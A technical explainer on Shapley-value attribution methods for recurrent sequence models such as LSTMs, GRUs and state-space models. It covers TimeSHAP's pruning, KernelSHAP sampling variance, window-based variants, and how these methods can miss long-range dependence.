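# Attribution methods for recurrent sequence models and long-range dependence

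## Recurrent models, hidden states and attribution scores

A recurrent model is a neural network that processes a sequence one event at a time. An event, such as a card payment, a word or one day's measurements of a patient, includes all its features. After each event, the model updates a vector called the hidden state and passes only that vector to the next step. Developers have used recurrent models for fraud detection, intensive-care monitoring, speech recognition and translation.

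An attribution method divides one prediction of a recurrent model among the past events, giving each event a score for its share. Fraud analysts and clinicians use these scores as explanations. A large score for an event a hundred steps earlier suggests that the hidden state carried information about that event through to the prediction. Whether it did depends on details of the model and the method, which require some notation to describe.

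### The recurrence and its gates

Write $x_t$ for the event at step $t$, $h_t$ for the hidden state after that event, and $T$ for the last step. Then every recurrent model has the form

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{output} = G(h_T),$$

where $F$ is the update, with the same weights at every step, and $G$ reads the prediction from the final state. The starting state $h_0$ is usually a vector of zeros. Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the simplest version, the Elman network, as $h_t = \phi(U h_{t-1} + W x_t + b)$, where $U$ and $W$ are weight matrices, $b$ is a bias vector and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function such as tanh. An event at step $k$ can affect the output only through the chain $h_k, h_{k+1}, \dots, h_T$. A transformer differs here, because its attention mechanism connects distant positions directly.

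The Elman network computes its whole state afresh at each step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a cell state $c_t$ that changes by addition:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad a_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The new cell is the old cell times the forget gate $f_t$, plus the new content $\tilde c_t$ times the input gate $i_t$. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives, as the vector $a_t$. Each gate is a vector of values between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current event and the previous $a_{t-1}$, for example $f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f a_{t-1} + b_f)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The new content has the same form with tanh in place of $\sigma$. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*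 (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) uses these equations; some other versions also feed the cell state into the gates. The hidden state of an LSTM is the pair $(c_t, a_t)$, since the next step needs both, although many papers call only $a_t$ the hidden state.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) of 2014 has no separate cell. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, give its update as

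$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t, \qquad \tilde h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1})\big).$$

In a GRU, the update gate $z_t$ sets the mixture of old state and new content, so the network cannot write more without keeping less, whereas an LSTM sets the two amounts independently. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the new content. Some texts, including *Text Classification Algorithms* (2019), swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$, so an update gate value of 0.9 can mean keeping nearly all of the old state in one implementation and overwriting nearly all of it in another.

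State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are the most prominent recent recurrent models. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, classify them as a subclass of recurrent networks. S4 updates its state linearly, and Mamba adds gates that depend on the input. These models are appealing partly because their computation grows in proportion to sequence length, while a transformer's grows with the square of the length.

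### Long-range dependence, memory and training

A task has long-range dependence if the correct output depends on events many steps earlier. A model trained on such a task can still lack memory of those events, where memory means that the model's final state differs according to what a distant event was.

The copy task shows that a model can fail to learn a long-range dependence that is present in its data. The model sees ten symbols, then a long run of blanks, and must then output the ten symbols in order. Dobson and Ragni trained three networks on this task with gaps of 100 and 250 steps. The plain recurrent network diverged in training. A second network, whose recurrent weights form an orthogonal matrix to keep gradients stable, briefly came close to a perfect score at 100 steps before falling back to the level of guessing, and it never rose above that level at 250. Their own design, which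 shifts each event's block of numbers down one place in a very long state, solved the task at both gaps, although the dependence was the same for all three networks. The results average only three training runs, and the plain network does not diverge with every activation function. The state in these experiments also grew with the length of the sequence, which an ordinary deployed model does not allow.

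Models fail to acquire memory largely because of how they learn. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and the error at step $T$ can correct what the model did at step $k$ only through the derivative of the late state with respect to the early one:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{k+2}}{\partial h_{k+1}}\,\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}.$$

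Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix of how strongly each entry of the new state responds to a small change in each entry of the old one. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that if every factor has a norm of at most some $\eta < 1$, the product shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{T-k}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, a signal from 100 steps back shrinks to less than 0.003% of its original size. The condition holds whenever the norm of the recurrent weight matrix, multiplied by the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for tanh, 1/4 for the logistic function), is below 1. If the factors have norms above 1, the product can explode, but it doesn't always. When the product vanishes, recent events dominate the weight updates, and training settles on solutions that use the recent past.

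Gates can reduce the vanishing-gradient problem. Along the direct path from one LSTM cell state to the next, the derivative is the forget gate. Over 100 steps, a gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 37% of the signal, compared with 0.003% for a gate that stays at 0.9. Arras and colleagues link forget gates at or close to one to the LSTM's ability to credit early and late inputs equally. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) derives the Jacobians for several gating schemes and finds that gates also change the effective learning rate and the direction of the weight updates.

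Chung and colleagues found that, on raw speech in sequences of 500 and 8,000 steps, LSTM and GRU networks had clearly lower prediction error than a plain tanh network with about the same number of parameters. On four sets of polyphonic music, the three networks had similar errors. Lower error is at best indirect evidence of memory, since a gated network may also make better use of the last few inputs.

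Stable gradients are not sufficient for learning long memory either. Zucchet and Orvieto analyse the simplest case, $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$, where $\lambda$ is a single number below 1. The closer $\lambda$ is to 1, the longer the state retains an input, but the more a small change in $\lambda$ alters the state, because the same weight acts at every step and the effects accumulate. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, their formulas show that raising $\lambda$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the mean squared state from about 5 to 50, and its mean squared derivative with respect to $\lambda$ from about 260 to 250,000. This sensitivity makes long memory hard to learn even when nothing explodes in the recurrence. Zucchet and Orvieto credit state-space models and LSTMs with designs that dampen the effect.

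An attribution method may correctly give an event a score near zero even when the event matters for the real outcome, because the model may not have learned the link. For example, a bank may know that a password change 200 steps ago matters for fraud, but a model that never learned this would not use the password change in its prediction.

### Attribution scores and the Shapley value

An attribution score $\phi_t$ is the number that a method gives to event $t$ for its share in one prediction. A share needs a point of comparison, the background: a sequence $B$ of zeros, average events or sampled events that stands in for what the method removes. Many methods obey completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the output minus the background output:

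$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \phi_t = f(X) - f(B),$$

where $f$ is the whole model, from sequence to prediction, and $X$ is the real sequence. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Arras and colleagues adapt to LSTMs, distributes the output itself, without subtracting a background output, so its totals are not comparable with those of a method that explains a difference. Completeness is also a weak guarantee. A method that assigned the entire difference to the last event, whatever the model, would satisfy it.

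The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, adds a rule for the division. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the events in a coalition $S$ keep their real values and background replaces the rest. With $N$ the set of all $n$ events, event $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

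The bracketed term is the change in output from adding event $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings in which exactly the events in $S$ come before $i$, so the formula averages the event's effect over all orderings.

For example, suppose a fraud model reads two events, a password change and then a large transfer. It outputs 0.02 when background replaces both, 0.10 with the password change alone, 0.12 with the transfer alone, and 0.80 with both. The password change raises the output by 0.08 if it is added first and by 0.68 if it is added second, an average of 0.38. The transfer raises it by 0.10 or 0.70, an average of 0.40. The two scores sum to 0.78, the full difference between 0.02 and 0.80.

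Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, once removal is defined, the Shapley value is the only additive division with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness gives a score of zero to an event that is already absent. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) gives a more useful version, in which an event scores zero if it does not change the output of any coalition. Consistency means that if an event's effect is at least as large in one model as in another for every coalition, its score in the first model must be at least as high. Older accounts often derive the same value from completeness, a zero score for events without effect, equal scores for interchangeable events, and additivity, which means that the scores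 for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

These axioms determine how to divide the output once $v$ is fixed, but not how to choose $v$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of $v$ as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two analysts can both compute exact Shapley values for the same prediction and get different results because they removed events differently. The axioms also treat events as an unordered set of players, without reference to their order in time or to a hidden state.

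Computing Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of compute. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) notes that summing over subsets requires $2^n$ model outputs instead of a pass through all $n!$ orders. For 10 events, that means 1,024 subsets instead of 3.6 million orders, but 139 events still have about $7 \times 10^{41}$ subsets.

### Three ways to pose the question

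To explain a recurrent model, the analyst must first choose the players, the units that receive attribution scores. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three options. Its example is a GRU that detects account takeover, in which a thief gains access to a customer's bank account. The GRU scores each transaction based on the account's history of transactions, logins and enrolments (changes such as a new password or device).

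**Freezing the hidden state** means holding $h_{T-1}$ at its real value and replacing only features of the current event. This works well for the narrow question of which details of the current transaction moved the score, given everything the model has retained so far. In the two-event example, the background output is now 0.10 because the state already contains the password change, and the transfer receives all of the remaining 0.70. The password change receives no score, although without it the transfer would have added only 0.10.

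Bento and colleagues place an intensive-care study in this group. In *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk*, Ho, Aczon and colleagues (2019) expressed each hourly prediction of a three-layer LSTM with 398 input features as a base value plus contributions from that hour's inputs. In their illustration, the predicted risk is 0.45 and the base is 0.15. They split the difference of 0.30 into 0.25 for a fall in heart rate, −0.15 for a rise in blood pressure and 0.20 for an unchanged dose of epinephrine. The base is the risk the model would have predicted had that hour brought no new measurements, so on the frozen-state reading it includes the effect of the patient's earlier course without dividing it among past events. This may suit a doctor who wants to know what changed in the last hour, but it cannot show that an event two days ago still raises the risk.

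**An attribution method can treat the whole state as one feature.** The state $h_{T-1}$ then joins the features of the current event as an additional player and receives its own score. A fraud analyst can see whether the history mattered and roughly how much, but the score doesn't separate yesterday's login from a password change 200 events ago. The analyst must also choose a value to represent an absent state, such as the zero vector or the average state of other customers. Either choice may pair a transaction with a state that the model would never reach before it.

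An analyst can perturb the whole sequence by replacing past events themselves and rerunning the recurrence, so that every later state changes accordingly. This method can score each event, each feature across the sequence, or each feature of each event. TimeSHAP works this way, using sampling and grouping to limit the computation.

An event's attribution score can depend heavily on how the method treats the hidden state. One of the sequences that Bento and colleagues examined had 286 events and a fraud score of 0.84. Perturbing the whole sequence gave an attribution score of 0.48 to an enrolment four steps before the current transaction, and 0.001 to the transaction itself. With a frozen hidden state, the enrolment could not have received any score. With the state treated as a single feature, it would have shared one score with the 284 other earlier events.

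Only the whole-sequence approach can give a distant event a score, and that score is an average over altered sequences. If an analyst replaces one past event, leaves all others real and sees the output change, the hidden state must have carried some difference between the two versions, because a recurrent model has no other route from past to output. A Shapley value averages that comparison with many others in which background has replaced other events too. The password change's score of 0.38 is the average of 0.68, the difference in output between the real sequence and one without the password change, and 0.08, the same difference when the transfer is missing from both sequences.

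## Computing Shapley values for past events

TimeSHAP, the whole-sequence method of Bento and colleagues, runs the model on many altered versions of a sequence and fits a linear function to the outputs. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

### Building the altered sequences

The sequence is a matrix $X$ with $d$ rows, one per feature, and $T$ columns, one per event. The background $B$ is a matrix of the same size. Bento and colleagues fill every column of $B$ with the average feature values in the training data. A vector $z$ encodes each coalition, with 1 for a real value and 0 for a background value.

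To score events, TimeSHAP uses a vector with $T$ entries and builds

$$X_{\text{event}}(z) = X D_z + B\,(I - D_z),$$

where $D_z$ is the diagonal matrix with $z$ on its diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying on the right switches whole columns on or off. With three events and $z = (1, 0, 1)$, the altered sequence has the real first and third events and a background event in between.

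To score features, $z$ has $d$ entries and the multiplication moves to the left:

$$X_{\text{feature}}(z) = D_z X + (I - D_z)\,B.$$

For feature scores, a zero in the coalition vector replaces one row of $X$ with the same row of $B$. If the row holds transaction amounts, every amount in the history changes to the average. The resulting score measures the amount's effect over the whole sequence, so an analyst cannot tell from it which event mattered. Event scores and feature scores both sum to $f(X) - f(B)$, because the full and empty coalitions produce the same two sequences for both. They divide one total in two ways, so adding them together would count that total twice.

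A cell is one feature of one event. For cells, the coalition becomes a matrix $Z$ of ones and zeros:

$$X_{\text{cell}}(Z) = X \odot Z + B \odot (J - Z),$$

with $J$ a matrix of ones. A sequence of 60 events with 10 features has 600 cells, far too many players, so TimeSHAP groups them. It merges the oldest events into one player by a procedure described below, computes event scores and feature scores, and keeps the events and features whose absolute score exceeds a threshold (0.1 in the fraud study). Each cell where a kept event meets a kept feature becomes a player. The remaining cells of each kept event form one player, and so do the remaining cells of each kept feature. One more player covers everything left over. In an illustration by Bento and colleagues with 60 events and 10 features, two events and three features pass the threshold, which gives $2 \times 3 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 13$ players.

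This grouping assumes that important cells lie where important events and important features cross, which can fail when effects within an event cancel out. If an unusual amount raises the output by 0.3 and a familiar device lowers it by 0.3 in the same event, the event's score is close to zero, so neither cell gets a separate score.

### The weighted regression

TimeSHAP turns the outputs into scores with KernelSHAP, the regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. With $m$ players, KernelSHAP approximates the model's output by

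$$g(z) = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i z_i$$

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error over coalitions, each with the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of players that keep their real values. The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. For ten players, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, which is 70 times less. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and the full coalition. In practice this means two constraints: $w_0$ must equal $f(B)$, and the other coefficients must sum to $f(X) - f(B)$. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression with these weights over all coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values.

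With many players, KernelSHAP has to use a sample of $K$ coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe a version that draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weight, so that each draw then counts equally. They give the solution in closed form:

$$\hat w = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - [f(X) - f(B)]}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right).$$

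Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\hat A$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the sample, and $\hat b$ is the average of $z$ times the difference between the coalition's output and $f(B)$. The fraction adjusts the coefficients so that they add up to the required sum. The scores therefore satisfy completeness for any sample, even a small or unrepresentative one, so a correct total does not show that the estimate is accurate.

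### Two recurrences worked by hand

Suppose a model follows the recurrence $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ with $h_0 = 0$ and outputs $h_3$. The inputs are $(4, 0, 1)$ and the background is zero. The state is 4, then 2, then $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. The table lists the model's output for all eight coalitions, along with that of a second model that caps $h_3$ at 1.

| Events at their real values | Output $h_3$ | Output capped at 1 |
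|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the uncapped model, events 1 and 3 each raise the output by 1 regardless of which other events are present, and event 2 never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore $(1, 0, 1)$, and the regression formula matches all eight outputs exactly.

The same argument works for any linear recurrence $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$. Substituting each state into the next gives

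$$h_T = a^T h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} a^{T-t} x_t .$$

If background $b_t$ replaces event $t$, the output changes by $a^{T-t}(x_t - b_t)$, and no other event appears in this expression. The change is the same for every coalition, so its average is too:

$$\phi_t = a^{T-t}\,(x_t - b_t).$$

This is a case of Lundberg and Lee's Linear SHAP, in which a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For a state with several dimensions, the power of $a$ becomes a power of the recurrence matrix.

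The score is the product of $a^{T-t}$, which describes the model's memory, and $x_t - b_t$, which describes how far the event lies from the background. Event 2 scores zero because its value equals the background value, even though the model retains half of any input at step 2. A zero score for a past event therefore doesn't prove that the model forgets that position. Because the memory factor shrinks with distance when $a = 0.5$, an event 10 steps before the prediction must lie about 1,000 times as far from the background as the current event to get an equal score.

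In the capped model, event 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if it is added before event 3, and has no effect if it is added after. The two orders are equally likely, so event 1 scores 0.5. By symmetry, event 3 also scores 0.5, and the result is $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$. Occlusion, which replaces one event at a time, gives every event a score of 0, because either event 1 or event 3 is enough to keep the output at 1.

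Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. If a customer asks whether the alert would have occurred without event 1, the answer is yes. To find out whether event 1 can drive the alert, an analyst also needs to look at the other coalitions. In this example the hidden state did carry event 1, since $h_3$ is 2 with it and 1 without it, but the output is saturated and doesn't respond to the difference.

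The regression also fits the capped model badly. With three players, all six intermediate coalitions have the same weight. The best-fitting coefficients, $(0.5, 0, 0.5)$, are the exact Shapley values, but they give predictions that are off by 0.5 for four of the six coalitions. Subtracting an event's score from the prediction therefore does not reliably give the model's output without that event. For event 1, it gives 0.5, but the true output is 1.

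### Why long histories defeat sampling

Bento and colleagues limited TimeSHAP to 32,000 sampled coalitions per explanation, which is enough to try every coalition of 14 events and nearly enough for 15. Of 1,000 randomly chosen sequences that the fraud model had flagged, only 10% were short enough for an exact calculation. The median sequence had 138.5 events and the longest had 2,187. For 139 events, 32,000 coalitions are about $5 \times 10^{-38}$ of the total.

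Even this tiny fraction can be enough to estimate the scores well. For a linear recurrence with 139 events, a few hundred random coalitions would normally give the exact scores, because the regression has only 139 unknowns and can fit the outputs exactly. Sampling becomes noisy when an event's effect depends on which other events are present, for example when a login matters only after a password change. The regression cannot fit the part of each output that comes from such combinations, and this adds error to all the coefficients. The scores are also small, since 139 events share a total that cannot exceed 1 when the output is a fraud probability.

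Suppose a program draws 32,000 coalitions from a sequence of 139 events, in proportion to the kernel weights. On average, a given event appears as the only real event about 21 times, with the same model output each time, while a given pair appears alone 0.15 times. The sample therefore has hardly any coalitions that isolate how an old event and a recent one act together, though it has many that show what an event does by itself.

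Covert and Lee measured the sources of KernelSHAP's error by explaining one census-income prediction 250 times. Almost all the error was variance between runs, with negligible bias. They also derived an unbiased variant and proved that its variance falls in proportion to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of sampled coalitions. If TimeSHAP follows the same rule, doubling the number of coalitions to 64,000 cuts the standard deviation by only 29%, and cutting it to a tenth takes 3.2 million. Bento and colleagues likewise found that using more coalitions took much more computation and did little to reduce the variance. The model must process the sequence again for every coalition, so even 32,000 coalitions require 4.4 million state updates for a history of 139 events.

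Paired sampling, which Covert and Lee propose, can give more precise scores from the same number of runs. The program follows each coalition with its complement, which keeps exactly the events the first one removed, so each event appears once at its real value and once as background. Covert and Lee proved that pairing lowers the variance of their unbiased variant under a condition on the model, even after counting both runs, and saw a similar gain for ordinary KernelSHAP. *Shapley Values* (2025) later proved that pairing improves the ordinary version too. Covert and Lee also show how to estimate the uncertainty of the scores during sampling, so a program can stop when they are precise enough. A fixed limit of 32,000 may be more than enough for one sequence and far too low for another.

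### Merging old events into one player

TimeSHAP's own answer to long histories is to reduce the number of players. Its pruning algorithm looks for a point in the sequence before which the events together seem not to matter:

1. Split the sequence into an old block, events 1 to $i$, and a recent block with the rest. Start with $i = T-1$, so that the recent block contains only the current event.
2. Run the model with neither block, the old block only, the recent block only, and both. From these four outputs, calculate the old block's exact Shapley value:

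$$w_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[v(\text{old}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{recent})\big]\Big).$$

3. If $|w_{\text{old}}|$ is below a tolerance $\eta$, merge events 1 to $i$ into a single player and stop. Otherwise lower $i$ by one and repeat.

Two of the four outputs are the same for every split, so a history of 139 events takes at most 278 model runs. TimeSHAP then merges the old events into one player and applies KernelSHAP to that player and the individual recent events. The old events still influence the explanation but share one score, and merging them doesn't change the total of the scores.

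Merging also saves computation because the old block has only two versions, real and background. A program can run each version once, store the hidden state at its end, and start each coalition from one of these two states. In the documentation for the TimeSHAP package, Bento and colleagues strongly recommend supplying the model's hidden states, which the package accepts to speed up the calculation.

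Bento and colleagues tested five tolerances on the 1,000 flagged sequences. In the results below, the merged block counts as one event. The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation of the scores over ten runs, divided by their mean.

| Tolerance $\eta$ | Mean length | Median length | Longest | Short enough for exact calculation | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
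| no pruning | 182.1 | 138.5 | 2,187 | 10.0% | 1.71 |
| 0.005 | 69.0 | 33 | 2,171 | 27.3% | 1.19 |
| 0.0075 | 58.4 | 27 | 1,376 | 32.7% | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 23 | 1,132 | 36.5% | 1.09 |
| 0.025 | 32.9 | 14 | 1,130 | 58.3% | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 19.7 | 9 | 879 | 78.8% | 0.68 |

They chose a tolerance of 0.025, which reduces the median sequence to a tenth of its length. In the 286-event sequence from the previous section, that tolerance merged the 277 oldest events and left nine with individual scores.

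The variation between runs is large in every row. Without pruning, an event with a mean score of 0.05 and a relative standard deviation of 1.71 would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and a single run could easily give it the wrong sign. At the chosen tolerance, the standard deviation is still about as large as the mean. Some of the improvement may come from merging rather than better estimates, because the ratio is highest for events whose mean score is near zero, and merging takes most of those events out of the calculation. Repeated exact calculations should agree with each other, so if 0.98 is an average over all sequences, including the 58.3% that allow exact calculation, the longer ones must vary by far more than 0.98. Anyone who reports TimeSHAP scores for a sequence with more than about 15 players after pruning should run it several times and give the spread.

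Pruning also helps least on sequences with long-range dependence. In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022) object that TimeSHAP assumes the earliest steps matter least, which may be false if, for instance, an anomaly occurs early in a recording. The objection is partly unfair, since the algorithm measures the old block before merging it. If an event 500 steps before the prediction adds 0.2 to the output and nothing offsets it, the block's score stays above the tolerance until the scan has passed that event. But the algorithm then leaves about 500 separate players, and one of the 1,000 sequences kept 1,130 at the chosen tolerance. With so many players, KernelSHAP again samples only a tiny share of the coalitions, so scores tend to be noisiest for the sequences with the clearest signs of long-range dependence.

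### How pruning can hide distant events

The tolerance applies to the score of a whole block, and a block can score close to zero even when individual events in it matter. The simplest case is when their effects cancel. Suppose an event 120 steps before the prediction has a score of +0.30, another 80 steps before it has a score of −0.29, and all their effects simply add. Once the scan has moved past the important recent events, the old block scores 0.01. This is below the tolerance of 0.025, so TimeSHAP merges the block and reports a single negligible score for it, even though replacing only the event 120 steps back would lower the output by 0.30.

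Continuing the scan would have revealed this. With the split placed 100 steps before the prediction, the old block contains only the first of the two events and scores 0.30. Each additional split requires two model runs, so there is little reason to stop early when looking for distant events. Bento and colleagues continued the scan for two sequences, and the old block's score fell steeply as the split moved back. For the sequence of 286 events, however, their plot covers only the most recent 50 positions, so it would not show a cancellation further back.

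Pruning can also fail without any opposing pair of events. Suppose the fraud model produces these outputs:

| Real events | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| old block only | 0.30 |
| recent block only | 0.70 |
| both | 0.50 |

The old block raises the output by 0.20 when the recent events are absent and lowers it by 0.20 when they are present, so its Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.20 - 0.20) = 0$. The recent block's value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.40$, which accounts for the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.50. A model might plausibly behave this way. For example, a history full of foreign transfers could look mildly suspicious by itself but make a new foreign transfer look normal for this customer.

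For the real sequence, removing the old block moves the output from 0.50 to 0.70, so the hidden state must have carried something about the old events that the model used. A larger sampling budget would not help, because the exact Shapley value is zero. The block's effect is visible in the two differences that the formula averages, +0.20 and −0.20, which TimeSHAP has already computed. A stricter rule would merge the block only if both differences are below the tolerance in absolute value. This rule detects the problem in the second example but not in the first, where both differences are 0.01, so a careful analyst needs both the stricter rule and the full scan.

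Merging can also change the scores of events outside the merged block. If the capped recurrence has inputs $(4, 2, 1)$, each event alone brings the output to the cap of 1, so each gets a third of the credit. If an analyst merges the first two events into one player, that player and the latest event are each sufficient alone, so each gets half. The combined share of the two older events falls from 0.67 to 0.50, and the latest event's share rises from 0.33 to 0.50, although the model and the sequence haven't changed. The same shift occurs if the output requires all three events together.

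### Windows, segments and groups of variables as players

Other methods merge events along the whole sequence instead of only at its beginning. Nayebi and colleagues developed WindowSHAP for clinical records, in which adjacent measurements are often nearly identical, so many neighbouring steps share one effect and each gets a very small score. WindowSHAP treats each variable's measurements within a time window as one player, then divides that player's score equally among the window's steps. For series of 120 hourly measurements, 10-hour windows reduced processor time by 80% compared with KernelSHAP.

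The equal division matters to anyone who uses the scores to tell when something happened. If one hour in a 10-hour window produces a score of 0.30, each of the ten hours receives 0.03. The total is correct, but the scores no longer show which hour produced it.

Dynamic WindowSHAP, a version with variable windows, is meant to recover the position of important events. It starts with one window over the full series, halves every window whose score exceeds a threshold, and repeats until no window exceeds it or the number of windows reaches a limit. This gives finer detail wherever scores are large, which avoids TimeSHAP's bias toward recent events. Cancellation is still a problem, because a window that contains +0.30 and −0.29 will not split. The published pseudocode also compares the signed score with the threshold, so a window with a large negative score will stay whole unless the programmer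 takes the absolute value.

Using a sliding window takes the least computation. *TSHAP* (Le Nguyen and Ifrim) treats the steps inside a window as one player and everything outside as the other. This is the same four-output calculation that TimeSHAP uses for pruning, but the window can be anywhere in the series. It requires no sampling of coalitions. TSHAP moves the window along the series, divides each window's score by the number of steps in it, and gives each step the average of these values over the windows that contain it.

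Le Nguyen and Ifrim tested TSHAP on synthetic series of 200 steps in which they knew which steps mattered. Its scores had a cosine similarity of 0.906 with the true ones, against 0.802 for WindowSHAP with fixed windows, and it took 6 seconds on the test set, compared with 534 for WindowSHAP. But the scores spread onto neighbouring steps, and only 49% of the steps that TSHAP marked as relevant were. A second stage, which joins adjacent high-scoring windows into one region and rescores it, raised this to 95% but found fewer of the relevant steps (78% instead of 98%). The model in this test was a hand-written rule, and the real-data tests used MiniROCKET, a convolutional classifier, so the figures show little about recurrent models. TSHAP also treats each window as a separate two-player game, so its scores need not sum to the prediction. In the capped example with inputs $(4, 2, 1)$, one-step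 windows would score 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5 when the output is 1.

*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim, 2026) compared these choices on recurrent models. The method builds its players from the data in two steps. First it groups variables that depend on each other statistically, such as the opening, low and closing prices of a stock index. Then it cuts each group's series where the distribution of values changes. Each player is one group of variables during one segment. On electrocardiogram recordings with 12,000 cells, this leaves about 32 players on average. The method estimates their Shapley values by adding the players in random orders and averaging the changes in output.

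Kim compared the methods with a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM. The test removes the highest-scoring cells first and records how much the model's loss rises. The table gives the area under the curve of loss against cells removed, where higher is better. Values are comparable only within a column because each dataset has its own scale of loss. SequenceSHAP, also in the table, scores contiguous stretches of time shared by all variables.

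| Method | Player | Phone motion sensors | Transformer load | Electrocardiogram | S&P 500 ($\times 10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | one cell | 0.523 | 10.344 | 0.066 | 1.18 |
| TimeSHAP | one event | 2.294 | 14.867 | 0.098 | 2.41 |
| WindowSHAP | fixed window | 1.912 | 17.344 | 0.087 | 1.62 |
| TSHAP | sliding window | 3.089 | 24.411 | 0.087 | 3.24 |
| SequenceSHAP | stretch of time | 3.453 | 22.208 | 0.132 | 3.70 |
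| GroupSegment-SHAP | variable group in a segment | 3.955 | 26.524 | 0.171 | 5.94 |

GroupSegment-SHAP had the highest value on all four datasets. It led the best competitor by between 9% and 61%, and the lead was statistically significant on each dataset. It also came first on all four with a Mamba model, although by only 2% on the electrocardiograms. Larger players generally did better than single events, which did better than single cells.

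Part of this ranking may come from the sampling budget. Kim gave every method the same nominal number of samples, but the running times suggest that the work per sample differed. On the transformer data, each additional sample took about 0.0005 seconds for KernelSHAP, 0.0075 for GroupSegment-SHAP and 0.04 for TimeSHAP. If one sample was a single coalition for KernelSHAP and a complete random order of players for the other two, KernelSHAP had far fewer model runs with which to score hundreds of cells. Its last place would then reflect too small a sample for so many players, rather than a poor choice of cells as players. A shortage of runs would not explain TimeSHAP's result, since it apparently had more runs than GroupSegment-SHAP.

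A separate experiment on the transformer data indicates that most of the gain comes from keeping related variables together, and less from finding better boundaries in time. The full method reached 25.86. The value fell to 23.25 when Kim replaced the data-driven segments with the same number of equal windows, and to 18.15 when Kim kept the segments but gave each variable its own players.

These results provide little evidence about distant events. A bidirectional LSTM contains a second network that reads the series backwards and reaches the earliest event in a window last, so that event can get a high score without long memory. The stock index windows were also short, at only 20 trading days. The electrocardiogram windows were the longest, at 1,000 steps, but each segment had to be at least 100 steps long, and the method cannot locate an event more precisely than that. Kim also ran a test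 on synthetic series in which the relevant cells were known. GroupSegment-SHAP recovered them best, with an average overlap of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for SequenceSHAP. Kim acknowledges, however, that these cells formed exactly the kind of group and segment that GroupSegment-SHAP looks for.

An analyst can instead choose the players to suit the question. Suppose the question is about a password change 200 steps before the prediction. The analyst can make that event its own player, merge everything older into one block, divide the steps after it into four blocks, and keep the last eight events separate. This gives 14 players and 16,384 coalitions, all of which can be evaluated within the budget that Bento and colleagues used, so the score has no sampling error. The score still depends on the block boundaries, as in the example with inputs $(4, 2, 1)$. Repeating the calculation with two or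 three other divisions would show how much.

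## Choosing what stands in for a removed event

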